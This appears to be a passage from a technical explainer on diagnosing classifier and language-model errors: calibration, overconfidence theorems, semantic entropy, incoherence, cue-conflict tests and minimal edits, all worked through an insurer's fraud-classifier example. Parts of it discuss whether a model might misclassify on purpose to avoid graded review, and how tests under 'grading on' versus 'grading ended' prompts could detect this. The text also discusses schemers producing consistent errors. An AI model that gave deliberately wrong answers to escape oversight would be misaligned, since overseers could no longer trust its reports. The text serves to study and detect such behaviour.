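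If developers trained the model once on settled cases, and it answers immediately and has no information about the review, the insurer can reasonably set purposeful errors aside and concentrate on the scanner and the witness box. If the prompt describes the grading and the model reasons about it, a purposeful error is worth considering, though still far from likely. Version B needs separate treatment because the insurer chose it over A on the basis of the grades. Even so, if the insurer told the frozen model that grading had ended, its labels might well stay the same. Finding the grades' influence would therefore mean examining how the insurer chose between versions, or repeating the choice with different grades.

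## Checking that the error is real and what the confidence means

An apparent error is a disagreement between the classifier and somebody's label, and the label may be wrong. The insurer therefore starts with a label audit, in which a senior claims handler re-examines the 212 disputed claims without knowing which verdict came from the model and which from the staff. She agrees with the model on 12, which leaves 200 errors. The model's confidence was above 0.95 on 170 of these.

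Auditing the disagreements alone can only lower the error count, because it misses claims that the staff and the model both misjudged. Checking a sample of the 788 agreements as well would correct for this. Some claims may also have no clear answer. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) distinguishes datasets that give each input a single label from datasets that record how several annotators' judgments were split. If three out of five handlers call a claim fraudulent, a verdict of "genuine" is not a clear error, but a confidence of 0.98 in either verdict is too high.

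A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 90% of the answers it gives with confidence 0.9 are right. The insurer's model is not calibrated on the new form. A calibrated model would be wrong on fewer than 50 of the 1,000 claims on average, even if it were more than 95% confident on all of them, and this one is wrong on 170. Whether this overconfidence suggests a purpose depends on where the confidence score comes from.

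### From scores to confidence

The last layer of a neural network classifier gives each label a score, which can be any number. The softmax function turns the scores f₁, …, f_K into probabilities:

P(label k) = e^(f_k) / (e^(f₁) + … + e^(f_K))

The exponentials make every term positive, and the division makes the probabilities add up to 1. The probabilities depend only on the gaps between scores. With two labels, a gap of 2 gives the leading label a probability of 0.88, a gap of 4 gives 0.98 and a gap of 10 gives 0.99995.

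This calculation does not include any measure of how familiar the input is. For example, a small network might use ReLU units, which pass on positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero, and have no bias terms (constants added at each layer). If it gives an input scores of 2 and 0, its confidence is 0.88. Multiplying every number in the input by five keeps the same units active and makes their outputs five times as large, while the inactive units stay at zero. The scores become 10 and 0, and the confidence rises to 0.99995, although the new input may lie much further from anything in the training data.

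Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that bias terms don't prevent this. Their theorem covers networks with ReLU or similar units and a linear output layer. Such a network divides the input space into finitely many regions, and within region l its scores are V^l x + a^l, where the matrix V^l has one row per label and a^l is a list of constants. If no V^l has two identical rows, then for almost every input x and any ε > 0, there is a multiplier α such that the network gives some label a confidence of at least 1 − ε on αx. As α grows without limit, the confidence tends to 1.

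This happens because the regions have flat sides, so a straight path outwards from the origin eventually enters a region and stays there. From then on, each score changes at a constant rate as α grows. If the rows differ, the rates differ too, except along a negligible set of directions. One score therefore exceeds the rest by a growing margin, and the constants in a^l become too small to matter by comparison.

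Hein and colleagues call their condition very weak and find it hard to imagine a normally trained network violating it. They also point out that temperature scaling, a common correction for overconfidence, doesn't solve the problem. Temperature scaling divides every score by a constant T before the softmax. With T = 5, scores of 10 and 0 become 2 and 0, but multiplying the input by five cancels the correction. Refusing low-confidence inputs doesn't help either, because these inputs get high confidence.

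The theorem needs inputs that can grow without limit, so it doesn't apply directly to images, whose pixel values have a fixed range. It also doesn't apply to networks with layer normalisation, which rescales the activity inside the network to a standard size. Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024) show in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* that the scores of such networks stay bounded. Most language models use some normalisation of this sort, and a text input such as a claim form can't be scaled up as the theorem requires. But bounded scores can still be 10 apart, so a confidence of 0.99995 remains possible on ordinary inputs.

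### What the remedies guarantee

Hein and colleagues' remedy is to train the classifier on noise images alongside real ones and penalise any confident answer to the noise. This reduced confidence on noise and on unrelated images, but it does not guarantee low confidence on inputs far from the training data.

Meinke and Hein (2019), in *Towards Neural Networks That Provably Know When They Don't Know*, supplied a guarantee. They estimate how common inputs like x are in the training data, p(x|in), and in a broad collection of other images, p(x|out). With M labels and a weight λ, the final probability is

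P(y|x) = [P(y|x, in) · p(x|in) + λ · p(x|out) / M] / [p(x|in) + λ · p(x|out)]

Near the training data, p(x|in) dominates and the classifier keeps its usual confidence. Meinke and Hein give p(x|out) the wider spread, so it dominates far from that data, where every label's probability tends to 1/M. They calculate a distance beyond which no label's probability exceeds (1 + ε)/M, and they can also cap the confidence over a whole neighbourhood of a given input. The correction never changes which label is most probable.

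Rashid and colleagues add an extra label for unfamiliar inputs. Its score depends on the squares of the last layer's input features, while ordinary scores depend on the features themselves, so the extra score grows faster. They prove that this prevents confidence in an ordinary label from tending to 1. They also prove that in ReLU networks, under a condition like that of Hein and colleagues, the extra label gets the highest score for almost every input that is far enough away.

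These remedies are designed to leave confidence high on inputs that resemble the training data, so they would not help much with the missing witness box, which makes new claims resemble old fraudulent ones.

### Drift towards a constant answer

Many unfamiliar inputs have the opposite effect. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found that as inputs became less like the training data, networks' predictions often moved towards a constant answer, close to the best one a network could give without seeing the input. For a classifier, that best answer is the frequency of each label in training. The pattern held across eight datasets, several network designs and three training objectives.

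Their explanation is that the network's weights respond to certain combinations of features in the training data. Unfamiliar inputs tend to match these combinations poorly, so the signal shrinks from layer to layer until the bias terms largely determine the output. Those bias terms encode something close to the constant answer.

Kang and colleagues also report exceptions. Adversarial images produced larger features in a digit classifier than normal images did, and moved its predictions away from the constant answer. When the researchers blurred photographs of faces, a network that estimates age drifted towards the constant. When they added speckled noise instead, it predicted higher ages and moved further from the constant. They suspect that the network had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles.

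These exceptions suggest when to expect each pattern. If an unfamiliar input lacks the cues that the network learned, the network's confidence should fall towards the class frequencies in the training data. If the input contains a learned cue at full strength or stronger, confidence should stay high or rise. Garbled text from the insurer's scanner fits the first case better, and the missing witness box fits the second. This is only a tendency, and Kang and colleagues say they cannot yet characterise when the drift occurs. Their evidence on text is also thin, because it comes from one set of product reviews, from which they kept only the misclassified ones to make the shift larger. Misclassified reviews probably get less confident predictions anyway.

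The constant answer can also look confident. If 98% of the old claims were genuine, a model fine-tuned on them might drift towards "genuine" with confidence 0.98 on any form it couldn't read. Nobody grades "genuine" verdicts, so a batch of confident ones on illegible claims could look like an attempt to avoid review. The insurer can check by submitting blank or scrambled forms. If these also come back "genuine" at about 0.98, drift is enough to explain the verdicts.

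### Confidence in a language model

For a language model, "confidence" can refer to at least three quantities. Token probability is the softmax probability of the token that expresses the label, and it is what the insurer has recorded. Stated confidence is the figure the model writes when asked how sure it is. The model generates this figure the same way it generates its verdict, so whatever distorts one may distort the other. Agreement is the share of repeated runs that give the same label.

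The probability a model assigns to an answer can differ widely from how often it gives that answer when sampled. In *Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026), a very small model, Qwen 0.5B, answered D to a multiple-choice question whose correct answer was B. Almost all the token probability was on D, yet five samples gave D, A, B, D and C. A letter with a probability of 0.999 would almost always come up five times out of five, so the two measurements presumably used different sampling settings. Anyone who records a confidence figure should record those settings too.

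Token probability is even less informative when the model reasons before its verdict. Once it has written that the witness box is empty and the claim therefore suspicious, the word "fraudulent" is almost certain to follow. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, cites a study of hard science questions by Bahuguna (2026) in which some samples disagreed with the majority answer. The median margin for these samples' own answers was 20.52 nats, or odds of roughly 800 million to one, similar to that of the samples that agreed.

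Agreement avoids this particular problem, and Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, developed the best-known measure based on it. They sample about ten answers to a question and group those that mean the same thing, which they define as each answer implying the other. If P(c) is the total probability of the answers in group c, rescaled so that the groups sum to 1, then

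semantic entropy = −Σ P(c) ln P(c), summed over groups

A simpler version uses the share of samples in each group as P(c). A classifier's labels need no grouping. If ten runs on one claim give "fraudulent" seven times and "genuine" three times, the entropy is 0.61, close to the two-label maximum of 0.69. If all ten runs agree, the entropy is 0.

Farquhar and colleagues scored each uncertainty measure by its AUROC, the probability that the measure ranks a randomly chosen correct answer as more certain than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random guessing gives 0.5. Across 30 combinations of model and task, semantic entropy averaged 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy calculated without accounting for meaning.

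"Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy" presents a method for detecting arbitrary errors, which change with the random seed. The paper excludes consistent errors caused by bad training data, systematic failures of generalisation, and models that "lie" in pursuit of a reward, because these have different mechanisms despite similar symptoms. The method is therefore not meant to detect either a shortcut or a purposeful error. A model that relies on the empty witness box will probably answer "fraudulent" ten times out of ten, with an entropy of 0, and a model that passes a doubtful claim to avoid being graded may be just as consistent.

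Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured how much this matters. They call an error self-consistent if the model's single most likely answer is wrong and 15 random samples all have the same meaning as that answer. They tested how well several measures separate correct answers from self-consistent errors and from other errors. The ranges below cover four language models and two sets of questions. The measure in the second row is the probability the model gives to "True" when asked whether its answer is true.

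| Measure | AUROC on inconsistent errors | AUROC on self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| Probability of "True" | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |

Semantic entropy was the best of the three on inconsistent errors but no better than guessing on self-consistent ones. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) notes that token probability can in principle catch an error that every sample repeats, because the model may give a low probability to an answer it keeps repeating. In Tan and colleagues' results, however, token probability seldom did much better than chance.

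Self-consistent errors are not rare, and larger models do not seem to make fewer of them. Tan and colleagues compared nine model sizes from two families and found that inconsistent errors fell sharply with size, while self-consistent errors held steady or rose slightly. *Semantic Energy* (2025) reports that in some datasets, nearly half of the answers that models repeat with identical meaning are wrong. On questions that target common misconceptions, *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports an AUROC of only 0.58 for semantic entropy.

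Reasoning appears to make the repetition worse. Althoubi compared Qwen3 models with written reasoning switched on and off, keeping the weights identical. The probability that two wrong answers to the same problem matched was higher with reasoning in all ten comparisons, rising from 0.65 to 0.77 for the smaller model on a set of four-option science questions. Many of the comparisons are statistically weak individually, so the result depends on all ten showing a change in the same direction. The models also made fewer errors overall with reasoning on. The smaller model tended to give higher probability to its correct answers when reasoning was off, but to its wrong answers when reasoning was on.

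### How calibration changes after a shift

Calibration is usually summarised by the expected calibration error. An analyst sorts answers into bins by confidence, takes the difference between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the differences, giving fuller bins more weight. If the insurer's top bin had an average confidence of 0.98 and an accuracy of 0.80, its difference would be 0.18. The result depends on the choice of bins, and a useless classifier can score well. For example, a classifier that gave every claim a 60% chance of being genuine would have almost no calibration error on the insurer's 1,000 claims, because about 60% of them are genuine. For this reason, *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026), an audit of recalibration for language models used as judges, relies mainly on measures that score each probability against the outcome.

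Calibration error can rise steeply when the inputs change. *Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026) trained a digit classifier on two collections of images and tested it on a third. Its calibration error was about 1.5 percentage points on the familiar collections and 16.2 on the new one. *Have I Seen Enough?* (2026) describes a small classifier that reads the internal activity of a video-language model and predicts whether the model has seen enough of a video to answer a question. Its calibration error was between 0.10 and 0.14 on familiar data and 0.81 on an outside benchmark. Its accuracy on that benchmark was 14% with the old decision threshold but 87% with one chosen for the new data, so it could still tell most cases apart even though its probabilities were very unreliable.

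A change in how common each label is can alone make a text classifier's confidence less reliable. *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (2026) altered the mix of labels in five datasets and tested several systems, including language models with no task-specific training. Under the strongest shift, calibration error grew for every system on four of the datasets. The insurer may have the same problem, since 40% of the checked claims are fraudulent and the share among its old claims could have been much lower.

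Calibration also depends on how confidence is measured. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) calibrated reasoning models in some languages and tested them in others. Token probabilities had a calibration error of 0.14, compared with 0.08 for an agreement-based method. A variant of this method that also used token probabilities did worse than the raw probabilities when transferred between sets of mathematics problems.

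Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) provide the broadest evidence on image classifiers in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* They trained 420 models on eight tasks with realistic shifts, such as a new hospital scanner or a different tissue stain. Classifiers built on large pretrained models were consistently better calibrated than those trained from scratch, and averaging several models helped further. For single models, the most effective step was adding a few unrelated images, in this case photographs of textures, to the data used to fit the calibration correction. Steps that improved calibration under shift often worsened it on familiar data.

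A correction fitted only to familiar data may not help on unfamiliar data. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of satellite-image classifiers, found that temperature scaling left one model's calibration error on cloudy images practically unchanged, at 0.400 before and 0.403 after. The insurer is better placed because it can fit the temperature to its 1,000 checked claims from the new form. But temperature scaling never changes which label has the highest score, so even after a perfect recalibration the model would make the same 200 errors, although its confidence would match its accuracy.

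### What confidence can contribute to the diagnosis

A model that relies on a shortcut should be confident even when it is wrong, because the cue is fully present and training taught the model that the cue is reliable. Ordinary failure therefore already predicts the high confidence of the 170 errors. Nobody has established whether a model that gives a wrong label to bring about some effect would be more or less confident than usual. The high confidence therefore doesn't favour the view that the errors are deliberate, since an observation favours an explanation only if it is more likely under that explanation than under its rivals. This holds even if the model could have answered correctly, which a later section explains how to test. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) documents highly certain errors by language models that could have given the right answer.

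How confidence changes is more informative than how high it is. In the skin-lesion case, an experimenter could fade the ruler out of a photograph step by step without changing the lesion. Suppose that confidence in "malignant" falls from 0.98 to 0.88, then to 0.5 when the ruler is barely visible. The shortcut explanation predicts this decline, and also that fading another object of the same size would have little effect. Neither prediction follows from the idea that the network errs in order to bring about surgery.

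The insurer could look for a purpose by applying the test of changed consequences to confidence as well as to labels. It could submit two copies of a claim, one with a note that reviewers will grade flagged claims and the other with a note that grading has ended. A model that relies on the witness box should be about equally confident on both copies. A consistent difference over many claims would be some evidence that the consequence matters, even if no label changed. Research on calibration has concentrated on changes in inputs and label frequencies, so researchers have little experience with this comparison.

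The insurer should compare odds instead of probabilities, because the softmax compresses large differences near 1. Confidences of 0.9995 and 0.99995 look almost identical, but the odds differ by a factor of about ten. The insurer should also submit each copy several times. *Typed Decision Models* found that one system, Jev, gave nearly the same labels on repeated identical calls but not the same probabilities. A difference between the two copies should therefore be ignored unless it exceeds that variation. Even a reliable difference could come from the wording alone, since words such as "review" and "grade" may have accompanied suspicious claims in the training text. A third copy, with a note that mentions reviews but leaves the consequences unchanged, would help separate the effect of the words from the effect of the grade.

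## Finding the pattern in the errors

After the label audit, the insurer had 200 confirmed errors. Repeated runs first separate the recurring errors from the intermittent ones. Comparisons between inputs then show which feature the recurring errors are associated with.

Skipping the reruns can waste a lot of work. *Do It Right! A Methodology for Successful NLP System Development* (2026), a guide to building language-processing systems, describes systematic errors as sharing one cause, so that a single repair removes many of them, and random errors as having no common cause. An analyst who tries enough features on random errors will still find one that seems to fit.

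### Errors that recur and errors that scatter

Suppose the insurer runs its model ten times on one fraudulent claim, and a share q of the runs wrongly return "genuine". Write the right answer as the pair (1, 0), with the first number for "fraudulent" and the second for "genuine". A correct run is then (1, 0), a wrong run is (0, 1), and the average run is (1 − q, q). The squared bias is the squared distance from the average run to the right answer. The variance is the average squared distance from each run to the average run. They come to

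squared bias = 2q²

variance = 2q(1 − q)

total error = squared bias + variance = 2q

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, define incoherence as the variance divided by the total error, which here is 1 − q.

| Wrong runs | Squared bias | Variance | Total error | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 of 10 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 5 of 10 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 of 10 | 0.08 | 0.32 | 0.4 | 0.8 |

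A majority vote over several runs will nearly always correct an error that the model makes on two runs in ten, but it can't correct one that the model makes every time. Hägele and colleagues saw both effects when they averaged answers from o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model. The variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers averaged, but the bias did not change.

With two labels there is only one way to be wrong, so incoherence on a single claim is the share of correct runs. More labels make the measure more informative, because a model can repeat one wrong answer or spread its answers over several. A model that divides all its answers equally among three wrong labels has an incoherence of 1/3. Pure guessing gives 0.5 for any number of labels. A value near 1 therefore indicates occasional slips by a model that is usually right, rather than random behaviour. These figures use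 squared distances. Hägele and colleagues mainly report a logarithmic version, but found qualitatively similar results with both.

To calculate incoherence for a set of claims, the analyst divides the sum of the variances by the sum of the total errors. The set should include all 1,000 checked claims, not only the 200 known errors. Suppose the model gets 180 claims wrong in every run and another 100 wrong in two runs out of ten. Each run then contains about 200 errors, including a different 20 or so from the unstable claims. Rerunning only the errors recorded in one run would miss the other 80 unstable claims. Over the whole set, the variance is 100 × 0.32 = 32 and the total error is 180 × 2 + 100 × 0.4 = 400, so the incoherence is 0.08 and the other 92% of the model's error is bias.

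Reruns are useless for a deterministic classifier such as the lesion network. It returns the same label every time it receives the same photograph, so all its errors would have an incoherence of 0. Its developers have to retrain it several times with new seeds (the random numbers that set the starting weights and the order of the examples) and treat each trained network as one run. This is the traditional use of the bias–variance split, and it tests whether an error recurs across training runs rather than across reruns of one network. If nine out of ten retrained networks call the same benign lesion malignant, the cause probably lies in the training data or the design. If only the deployed network does so, the error is an accident of one training run, although that network will go on making it. Such accidents can be common. Hägele and colleagues cite work by Bui and colleagues (2025) in which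 models with identical accuracy could disagree on 70% of individual predictions across seeds.

A language model also becomes deterministic, or nearly so, if the operator turns off random sampling. The insurer can then vary the worked examples in the prompt. For their multiple-choice questions, Hägele and colleagues used ten sets of examples and drew three random samples with each.

Ten runs that give the same verdict on a claim are weaker evidence than ten independent opinions. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found that repeated verdicts on the same item were strongly correlated in every model and prompt condition it examined.

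Models often repeat the same error even when many wrong answers are possible. *VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (2026) tested vision-language models on a path-following task whose answer is a sequence of eight colours. Each of six models attempted 300 images three times. When two runs both failed on an image, they produced the same wrong sequence in 42% to 74% of cases, depending on the model. Independent guesses would almost never match, because there are so many possible sequences.

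### Longer reasoning and scattered errors

Hägele and colleagues introduced incoherence to study whether future AI systems will fail by consistently pursuing goals nobody intended or by being a "hot mess" whose actions serve no goal. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and open Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters, all from 2025. The tasks included hard science questions (GPQA), general-knowledge questions (MMLU), 500 software repairs that unit tests could score (SWE-bench Verified), and questions about safety-related attitudes, such as attitudes to being disconnected. They generally took at least 30 samples per question.

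When the researchers sorted questions by how long a model reasoned about them, incoherence rose with reasoning length. Models tend to reason longer about harder questions, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question. For the science questions and software repairs, they split the attempts by median length. The longer attempts were substantially more incoherent, although their accuracy was about the same. A larger reasoning budget slightly reduced incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4.

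Model size had no consistent effect on incoherence. Larger Qwen3 models were less incoherent on easy general-knowledge questions, but on the hardest ones incoherence stayed level or rose noisily with size. Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks to imitate an optimiser, a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. Larger networks reduced their bias much faster than their variance, so they learned the target sooner than they learned to reach it reliably. The researchers conclude that when advanced systems fail at complex tasks, their failures will probably be inconsistent and won't reflect a stable goal.

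Althoubi found that switching reasoning on made a model's wrong answers more alike. This finding and that of Hägele and colleagues can both hold despite the apparent conflict, because the studies used different comparisons and measures. Althoubi compared reasoning with no reasoning and counted matches among wrong answers only. Hägele and colleagues compared long reasoning with short reasoning, and their measure also depends on how often the model is right. The insurer should keep the reasoning setting fixed across reruns, because changing it may change the result.

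### Objections to the measure

*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a forum post, objects that the share of a model's error due to variance doesn't measure how large the error is. It gives the example of a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001, which would be almost entirely incoherent, and questions the conclusion that such a model won't pursue a harmful goal. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, one of the paper's authors, replied that this would be a much better position, because any goal the model was not trained to pursue would vary between copies and over time.

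The reply is reasonable if the bias is negligible, but variance's share of the total error can't establish that on its own. Suppose a model gets 50 claims wrong in every run and makes no other errors, so its incoherence is 0. Now suppose it also gets each of 750 other claims wrong in one run out of ten. Its incoherence rises to 0.54, though it still gets the same 50 claims wrong every time. If those 50 errors served a purpose, the extra noise would make the model look less purposeful. The insurer should therefore record how many errors recur as well as variance's share of the total error.

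The same post points out that a broken model that always returns one answer counts as perfectly coherent, and so does a rock. Sohl-Dickstein agreed about the broken model, but said the measure is undefined for the rock until somebody specifies an objective for it. This objection is probably the most important one for a diagnosis, because a model that drifts towards "genuine" on forms it can't read would make perfectly repeatable errors on the fraudulent ones, just as a model that avoids review would.

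Incoherence also pools failures with different causes. A model's answers may vary because it loses track of an instruction during a long chain of reasoning, because it only sometimes checks a fact it needs, or because the evidence is evenly balanced. Hägele and colleagues split bias into two parts as well, the model's average departure from its training objective and that objective's departure from what the developers intended. They believed the second part was not meaningful in their tasks, so the experiments provide little evidence about systems trained towards the wrong target. In the discussion under the critical post, one member of the team conceded that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. In their summary of the work, which they revised after the criticism, Hägele and colleagues also acknowledge that the method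 needs well-defined right answers and so can reveal little about hidden objectives.

Another forum post, *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper*, questions the comparison of long and short attempts. A long argument can plausibly support more of the available answers than a short one, so the extra variation may come from the questions rather than the models. The correlation still holds, but its cause is uncertain.

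Kinne (2026), in *The Blind Spot in AI Safety*, argues that a model can give consistent answers that drift steadily away from reality, and that measures of consistency will not detect the drift. Kinne founded a venture that sells a method for detecting it. The argument is weaker where someone has current, correct labels, because steady drift then shows up as bias. It applies fully to an insurer that stops checking claims by hand and monitors only the consistency of the model's answers.

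### What a recurring error leaves open

Sohl-Dickstein wrote that a deceptive schemer, a system that hides its pursuit of an unwanted goal, "maps cleanly onto bias-dominated failures". A shortcut such as a ruler detector also produces bias-dominated failures, because it gives the same wrong answer whenever the cue is present. A purposeful model has the same reason to err each time it meets the same claim under the same conditions. Low incoherence is therefore not evidence for a purpose over a shortcut.

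High incoherence is more informative. If the model passed a particular fraudulent claim in only two of ten runs under identical conditions, a goal of avoiding review would be a poor explanation, because the model could have avoided review just as easily in the other eight. Such a goal would still be possible, since the system might vary its answers to avoid an obvious pattern, or might often fail to carry out its plan. But these are extra assumptions, and ordinary noise could explain the result without them.

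In the insurer's case, the model got the same 180 claims wrong in every run, so noise can account for only about a tenth of the errors. The rest must have a cause that is present each time the model processes the claim.

### Grouping the errors

The simplest way to group errors is by direction. Of the insurer's 200 errors, 190 pass fraudulent claims as genuine and only 10 flag honest ones. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) describes random error as having no consistent direction, whereas a systematic error might be a language model's tendency to give higher scores than human annotators. The missing witness box would make honest claims look fraudulent, so it can explain at most the 10 false alarms. Whatever caused the other 190 errors makes fraudulent claims look genuine.

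The insurer can then compare error rates, rather than counts, across claim types, lengths, amounts and scanning batches. If three quarters of all claims concern cars, about 150 of the 200 errors would be expected to concern cars even if claim type had no effect. For language models, *Do It Right!* also recommends testing whether errors vary with the wording of the prompt. Such variation would suggest that the model is responding to surface form.

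A model's errors can be concentrated on a single input value. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, took nine templates for school mathematics problems and generated about 100,000 versions of each by changing the names and numbers. They tested three small language models that rarely failed. In one template, a certain fraction of a juggler's golf balls are blue. That fraction was 2/7 in about 82% of gpt-oss-20b's failures on the template. In one example, the model calculated 2/7 of 84 as 12 instead of 24. A single value accounted for 86% of a Qwen model's failures on another template and 81% of a Gemini model's failures on a third. Taking a majority vote over more answers filtered out incidental slips and made the remaining errors more concentrated.

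Kim and colleagues reported only combinations of model and template that produced enough failures to analyse, and mathematics templates have much tidier features than insurance claims. Still, the study supports the lesson of Brown and Young's mazes that a consistent pattern need not have a purpose, since there is no reason to think gpt-oss-20b gains anything from miscounting blue golf balls.

Grouping the insurer's errors on the new form cannot reveal the effect of a feature that every claim on that form shares. Suppose staff typed "policy verified" on the old form after confirming a customer's cover, and these words seldom appeared on claims that turned out to be fraudulent. The new form prints the words on every claim. A model that had learned to treat them as a sign of honesty would now count them in favour of every claim, but a table of errors on the new form would have no claims without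 the words for comparison.

Analysts therefore need to look for candidate features in the training data as well. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) automated this search for text classifiers. They gave a language model unlabelled training examples and asked it for surface patterns that should be irrelevant to the task. The model wrote each pattern as a small program that returns true or false for any text, such as a test for the word "never". They then measured which patterns were associated with a label, corrected for the number of patterns tested, and kept only associations that reappeared in a separate part of the data.

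The MNLI dataset contains pairs of sentences, and the classifier must decide whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The odds that a pair is a contradiction are 2.86 times as high when the word "never" is present. A classifier could use such an association as a shortcut, but the association doesn't show that any particular classifier did.

### Inputs on which two cues disagree

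A ruler detector and a tumour detector give nearly the same labels on the training photographs. A cue-conflict input separates them because it contains only one of the two features, such as a benign lesion with a ruler or a malignant lesion without one.

In the best-known image study of this kind, from 2019, Robert Geirhos and colleagues altered pictures so that an object kept its shape but had the surface of something else, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. People mostly named the shape, while standard image networks of the time mostly named the texture. The networks' accuracy on ordinary photographs had not made this tendency obvious.

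To score the lesion network, an experimenter could collect images of 100 benign lesions with rulers and 100 malignant lesions without them. If the network called 90 of the first group malignant and 85 of the second group benign, its answers would match the presence or absence of a ruler in 175 of 200 cases. Both groups are necessary because a network that called everything malignant would match in all of the first group. It would match in none of the second, and a total of 100 out of 200 is no evidence that it uses rulers.

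Existing data sometimes contain enough examples where a feature and its usual label conflict that no new inputs are needed. Ravuru and Srivastava looked at examples that had a suspect feature but whose correct label was not the one usually associated with it. For "never", these would be sentence pairs that contain the word but are not contradictions. If a classifier still answers "contradiction" more often on these pairs than on pairs without the word, the word remains a suspect. The result is not conclusive, because sentences with "never" may differ from other sentences in other ways.

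In the insurer's case, every fraudulent claim on the new form is a cue-conflict input, because its contents point to fraud while the words "policy verified" point to honesty. On a genuine claim the two cues agree. A model that relied on the words would therefore make almost all its errors on fraudulent claims, even if it had no preference for one kind of error over the other. The insurer's model passes 190 of roughly 400 frauds, so on this explanation it would be following the words in nearly half of the conflicts and the contents in the rest. Genuine claims without the words would test the opposite conflict. A model that relied heavily on the words should flag more of these claims.

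Cue-conflict tests can only compare features that somebody has thought of. In CoinRun, separating the coin from the right-hand end of the level didn't show whether the agent was heading right or for the wall. Artificial combinations may also be strange enough to cause errors themselves, particularly when a ruler is pasted onto a photograph.

### Minimal edits

A minimal edit changes the suspect feature in a single input and leaves everything else alone, so each input serves as its own comparison. For a classifier that gives input x a probability p(y | x) for label y, the effect of an edit is

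Δp = p(y | edited x) − p(y | original x)

If "never" causes a classifier to answer "contradiction", removing the word without changing the relation between the sentences should lower the probability of that label, making Δp negative. Ravuru and Srivastava averaged Δp over many pairs and required the average drop to be large enough and statistically reliable. One language model wrote the edits, a program checked that the feature was gone, and a second language model judged whether the meaning was unchanged. If either check failed, the first model tried again.

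They applied this test to BERT and RoBERTa, two language models trained on MNLI. It confirmed nine of ten candidate features for BERT but only six for RoBERTa, which did not rely on features associated with contradiction that BERT used. Both models had learned from the same data, so the difference could not have been predicted from the correlations in that data. In a sentiment task, where the model judges whether a text is favourable, the method confirmed no features.

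If an edit correctly identifies a feature as the cause of an error, training that removes the model's dependence on that feature should also reduce the error. Ravuru and Srivastava found some further support for their edit results this way. They used the confirmed features to rebalance the data for additional training, which raised accuracy by up to 12.58 percentage points on HANS, a test where misleading word overlap defeats common shortcuts. Similar training did not help in the sentiment task, where the edits had shown no such dependence.

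When a text in the study contained several suspect features, the editing model usually removed them together, so some of the effect credited to one feature may belong to another. A language model's judgement that an edit preserved the meaning can also be wrong. For reward models, which score answers in order to train other models, Ravuru and Srivastava found only correlations between surface features and preferences in RewardBench2, a dataset for evaluating reward models. These correlations do not establish that any reward model relies on those features.

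An edit can be as simple as changing the order of the options. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) examined errors on GPQA that looked like firm mistakes. For 28% of the questions, every person who ran GPT-4.1 got a confident wrong answer. GPT-4.1 and the smaller GPT-4.1-mini then answered 48 questions with the options in the original order and in two random orders, with 50 samples each time. GPT-4.1-mini's majority answer had the same content in all three orders for only 35% of the questions, and GPT-4.1's for 56%. GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy fell from 0.50 to 0.29, although the margins of error overlap with so few questions.

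Many of these answers therefore depended partly on position. An analyst who reran the questions in a fixed order would have correctly classed the resulting errors as bias, but might then have looked for a false belief about chemistry. If the insurer's prompt always lists "genuine" before "fraudulent", the insurer can easily test for the same effect by swapping them.

For the main edit, staff retype all 1,000 claims on the old form, keeping the facts, the prompt and the review procedure unchanged. The model's errors fall from 200 to 40, so the new form is responsible for most of the original errors. But retyping is far from a minimal edit, because it removes the automatic words "policy verified", restores the witness box, changes the layout and replaces any text that the scanner garbled.

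Smaller edits can separate these possibilities. If the automatic words are the cause, deleting them from the new form should bring the errors down to around 40, and adding them to every claim on the old form should push the errors up towards 200. If the scanner is the cause, deleting the words will change little, but using clean text on the new form will remove most of the errors. As a control, deleting another printed phrase of similar length would show how much of the change comes from editing the form at all.

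### Why one-sided errors look purposeful

The 190 missed frauds were all errors in the same direction, and in each case the model also avoided a review. The model flagged about 220 claims, of which only 10 were honest, so reviewers would uphold about 95% of the labels they graded. A model that wanted good grades might produce this record, but so might selection by grades, as with version B.

Three ordinary causes also produce one-sided errors. The first is a shortcut based on a cue that appears on every claim and always pushes the classifier toward the same label, as "policy verified" does.

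Class imbalance, in which one label is much more common than another in training, has a similar effect. Suppose only 2% of the old claims were fraudulent, so the odds of fraud before reading a claim were 1 to 49. A classifier that weighs evidence correctly multiplies these odds by how many times more likely the claim's contents are if it is fraudulent than if it is genuine. It will label the claim "fraudulent" only if this ratio exceeds 49. Among the 1,000 checked claims, about 40% are fraudulent, so the odds are 2 to 3 and a ratio above 1.5 is enough. A model that still used the old odds would label every claim with a ratio between 1.5 and 49 as genuine, and nearly all the additional errors would be missed frauds.

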